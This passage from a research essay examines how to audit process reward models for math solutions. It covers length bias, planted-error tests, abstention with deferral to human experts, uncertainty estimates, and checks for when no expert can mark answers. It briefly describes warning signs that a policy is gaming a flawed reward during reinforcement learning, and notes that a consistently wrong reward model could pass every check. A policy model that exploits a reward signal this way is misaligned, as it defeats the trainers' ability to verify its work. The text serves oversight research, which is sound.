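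Given the argument about the four rules, it would probably be more informative to compare PRMs trained on different kinds of label. A PRM trained on human marks and one trained on Monte Carlo labels should disagree about a false step that leads to the right answer, such as the slip in 41². A third trained on Lean's labels might disagree with both about the false claim in the last line. If the PRMs' training labels all come from the same source, we can't tell which rule they follow, even if they agree completely.

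### Tests that leave the mathematics unchanged

Some changes to a solution shouldn't affect its score, and a trainer can make them on any prompt, with or without labels. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps without changing their meaning, either by repeating text or by having a language model rewrite them more wordily. PRMs consistently gave the longer versions higher scores.

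Correcting for length also improved one PRM's selection of solutions. When it was used to pick the best of 16 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the correction raised accuracy on MATH500 from 44.8% to 49.2%, and the chosen solutions were 44% shorter. Subtracting a penalty for length instead left accuracy at 44.8%. Training the correction required step labels, although the problem could be detected without them.

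Replacing the question with an unrelated one is a similar test, and the PRMs that Tiwari and colleagues examined did not always pass it. A trainer can also plant errors. Changing 7 × 8 = 56 to 7 × 8 = 54 in a solution makes the line wrong whatever the problem is, so the share of such changes that the PRM misses gives an error rate on the unlabelled prompts. This rate is likely to be too low, because planted errors are probably easier to catch than the mistakes a strong policy makes.

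During reinforcement learning, the trainer can watch for the warning signs seen in the uPRM and ScalePRM experiments, such as a jump in reward, suddenly shorter responses or a growing number of steps. Because of the length bias, the trainer can also track the length of each step. A change in length is a good reason to stop and read some of the solutions, though it doesn't prove there is a fault, since harder problems often need longer solutions.

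### Leaving doubtful cases to people

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, suggested two uses for a reward model that can express uncertainty. First, its uncertainty could be used to choose the inputs where labels would help most. Duan and colleagues' PRM does this, but gets the labels from a stronger model instead of a person. Second, the system could defer to people on inputs unlike its training data. Declining to judge an input is called abstention. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a system that abstains can pass the case to a human expert or a more powerful model, or collect more data.

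Abstention lowers the error rate only if the cases passed to experts are wrong more often than the rest. Suppose 12 of 100 accepted solutions are wrong, and the PRM passes the 20 with the lowest confidence to experts. If those 20 include 8 of the errors, the other 80 contain 4, an error rate of 5%. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the error rate among the 80 stays at about 12%. *Trust but Verify* (2026) therefore treats precision at a given level of coverage (the share of cases the system decides without abstaining) as the quantity to measure.

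Unfamiliar prompts are hard to recognise from a reward model's scores. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small reward model for English summaries on texts translated into French, Spanish and German. Given one familiar and one translated prompt, a measure based on the model's raw scores picked out the translated one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It picked out translated responses 73% of the time.

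Fortunately, translating the responses also hurt accuracy more, lowering it from 72% to 66%, while translating the prompts lowered it to 70%. When LeVine and colleagues scrambled the words of the responses by varying amounts, the model was most overconfident on moderately scrambled text, and its confidence was suitably low on gibberish. The solutions most likely to mislead a reward model may therefore be those that differ only somewhat from its training data, which are also harder to detect.

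*Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of abstention in step-by-step marking. Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct judged 1,152 steps from PRM800K, of which 129 were wrong. It wrote ten assessments of each step, and a verdict counted as more uncertain the more evenly these split between "error" and "no error". Leaving out the most uncertain verdicts improved the F1 score for finding errors on the rest. In pairs of one right and one wrong verdict, the wrong one was more uncertain 68% of the time.

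The judge was weak. It judged about 77% of the steps correctly, while calling every step correct would have achieved about 89% accuracy. It was a general mathematical model following instructions and had not been trained as a PRM. The problems came from MATH, so the test did not cover unfamiliar problems. Ye and colleagues dropped the uncertain steps instead of passing them to anyone.

Work on trained PRMs has used uncertainty for other purposes. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a PRM that gives each step a score $\mu$ and a second number $\kappa$ for how firmly the evidence supports that score. The uncertainty is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(\kappa+1)}$, so a score of 0.8 has an uncertainty of 0.18 if $\kappa$ is 4 and 0.04 if $\kappa$ is 99. The system stops sampling when one solution is clearly ahead and otherwise tries new continuations from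 doubtful steps. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than generating 16 full solutions and slightly raised accuracy. However, in Qiao and colleagues' tests, the same kind of PRM had a higher calibration error than an ordinary one, 0.286 against 0.257. Park and colleagues mention answering "I don't know" as a possible use of calibrated scores, but in their experiments they gave the hardest problems the most samples.

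None of these studies tests a PRM that refers uncertain cases to people when problems are unfamiliar, which is what Leike and colleagues had in mind. Reinforcement learning with such a PRM would also need a rule for cases that an expert has not yet reviewed. Giving them zero reward would make the policy less likely to use unfamiliar but correct methods, while leaving them out of training would remove much of the feedback on the hardest problems.

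### When no expert can mark the answer

Audits, calibration tests and handing cases to people when the PRM abstains all require someone who can tell a right solution from a wrong one. If nobody can, a trainer can still test the PRM on harder labelled problems, compare it with other PRMs, reword solutions, plant errors in them and monitor the policy's output. These checks can expose a bad PRM, but passing them is weaker evidence that a PRM is good, because one that makes the same mistake consistently could pass them all. For example, a PRM that scored the claim about 41 as correct might give it the same score in any wording, match the scores of other PRMs that make the same mistake, and catch every planted arithmetic error.

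People can sometimes check part of a solution even when nobody can mark the whole. Lean can confirm a step that someone has translated correctly, and a short program can search for counterexamples to a general claim. Evaluating n² + n + 41 for each n up to 44 and factoring the results would refute the claim about 41, and the person running the program wouldn't need to know the answer to the original problem. Many steps in research mathematics, and most in law or history, have no such test.
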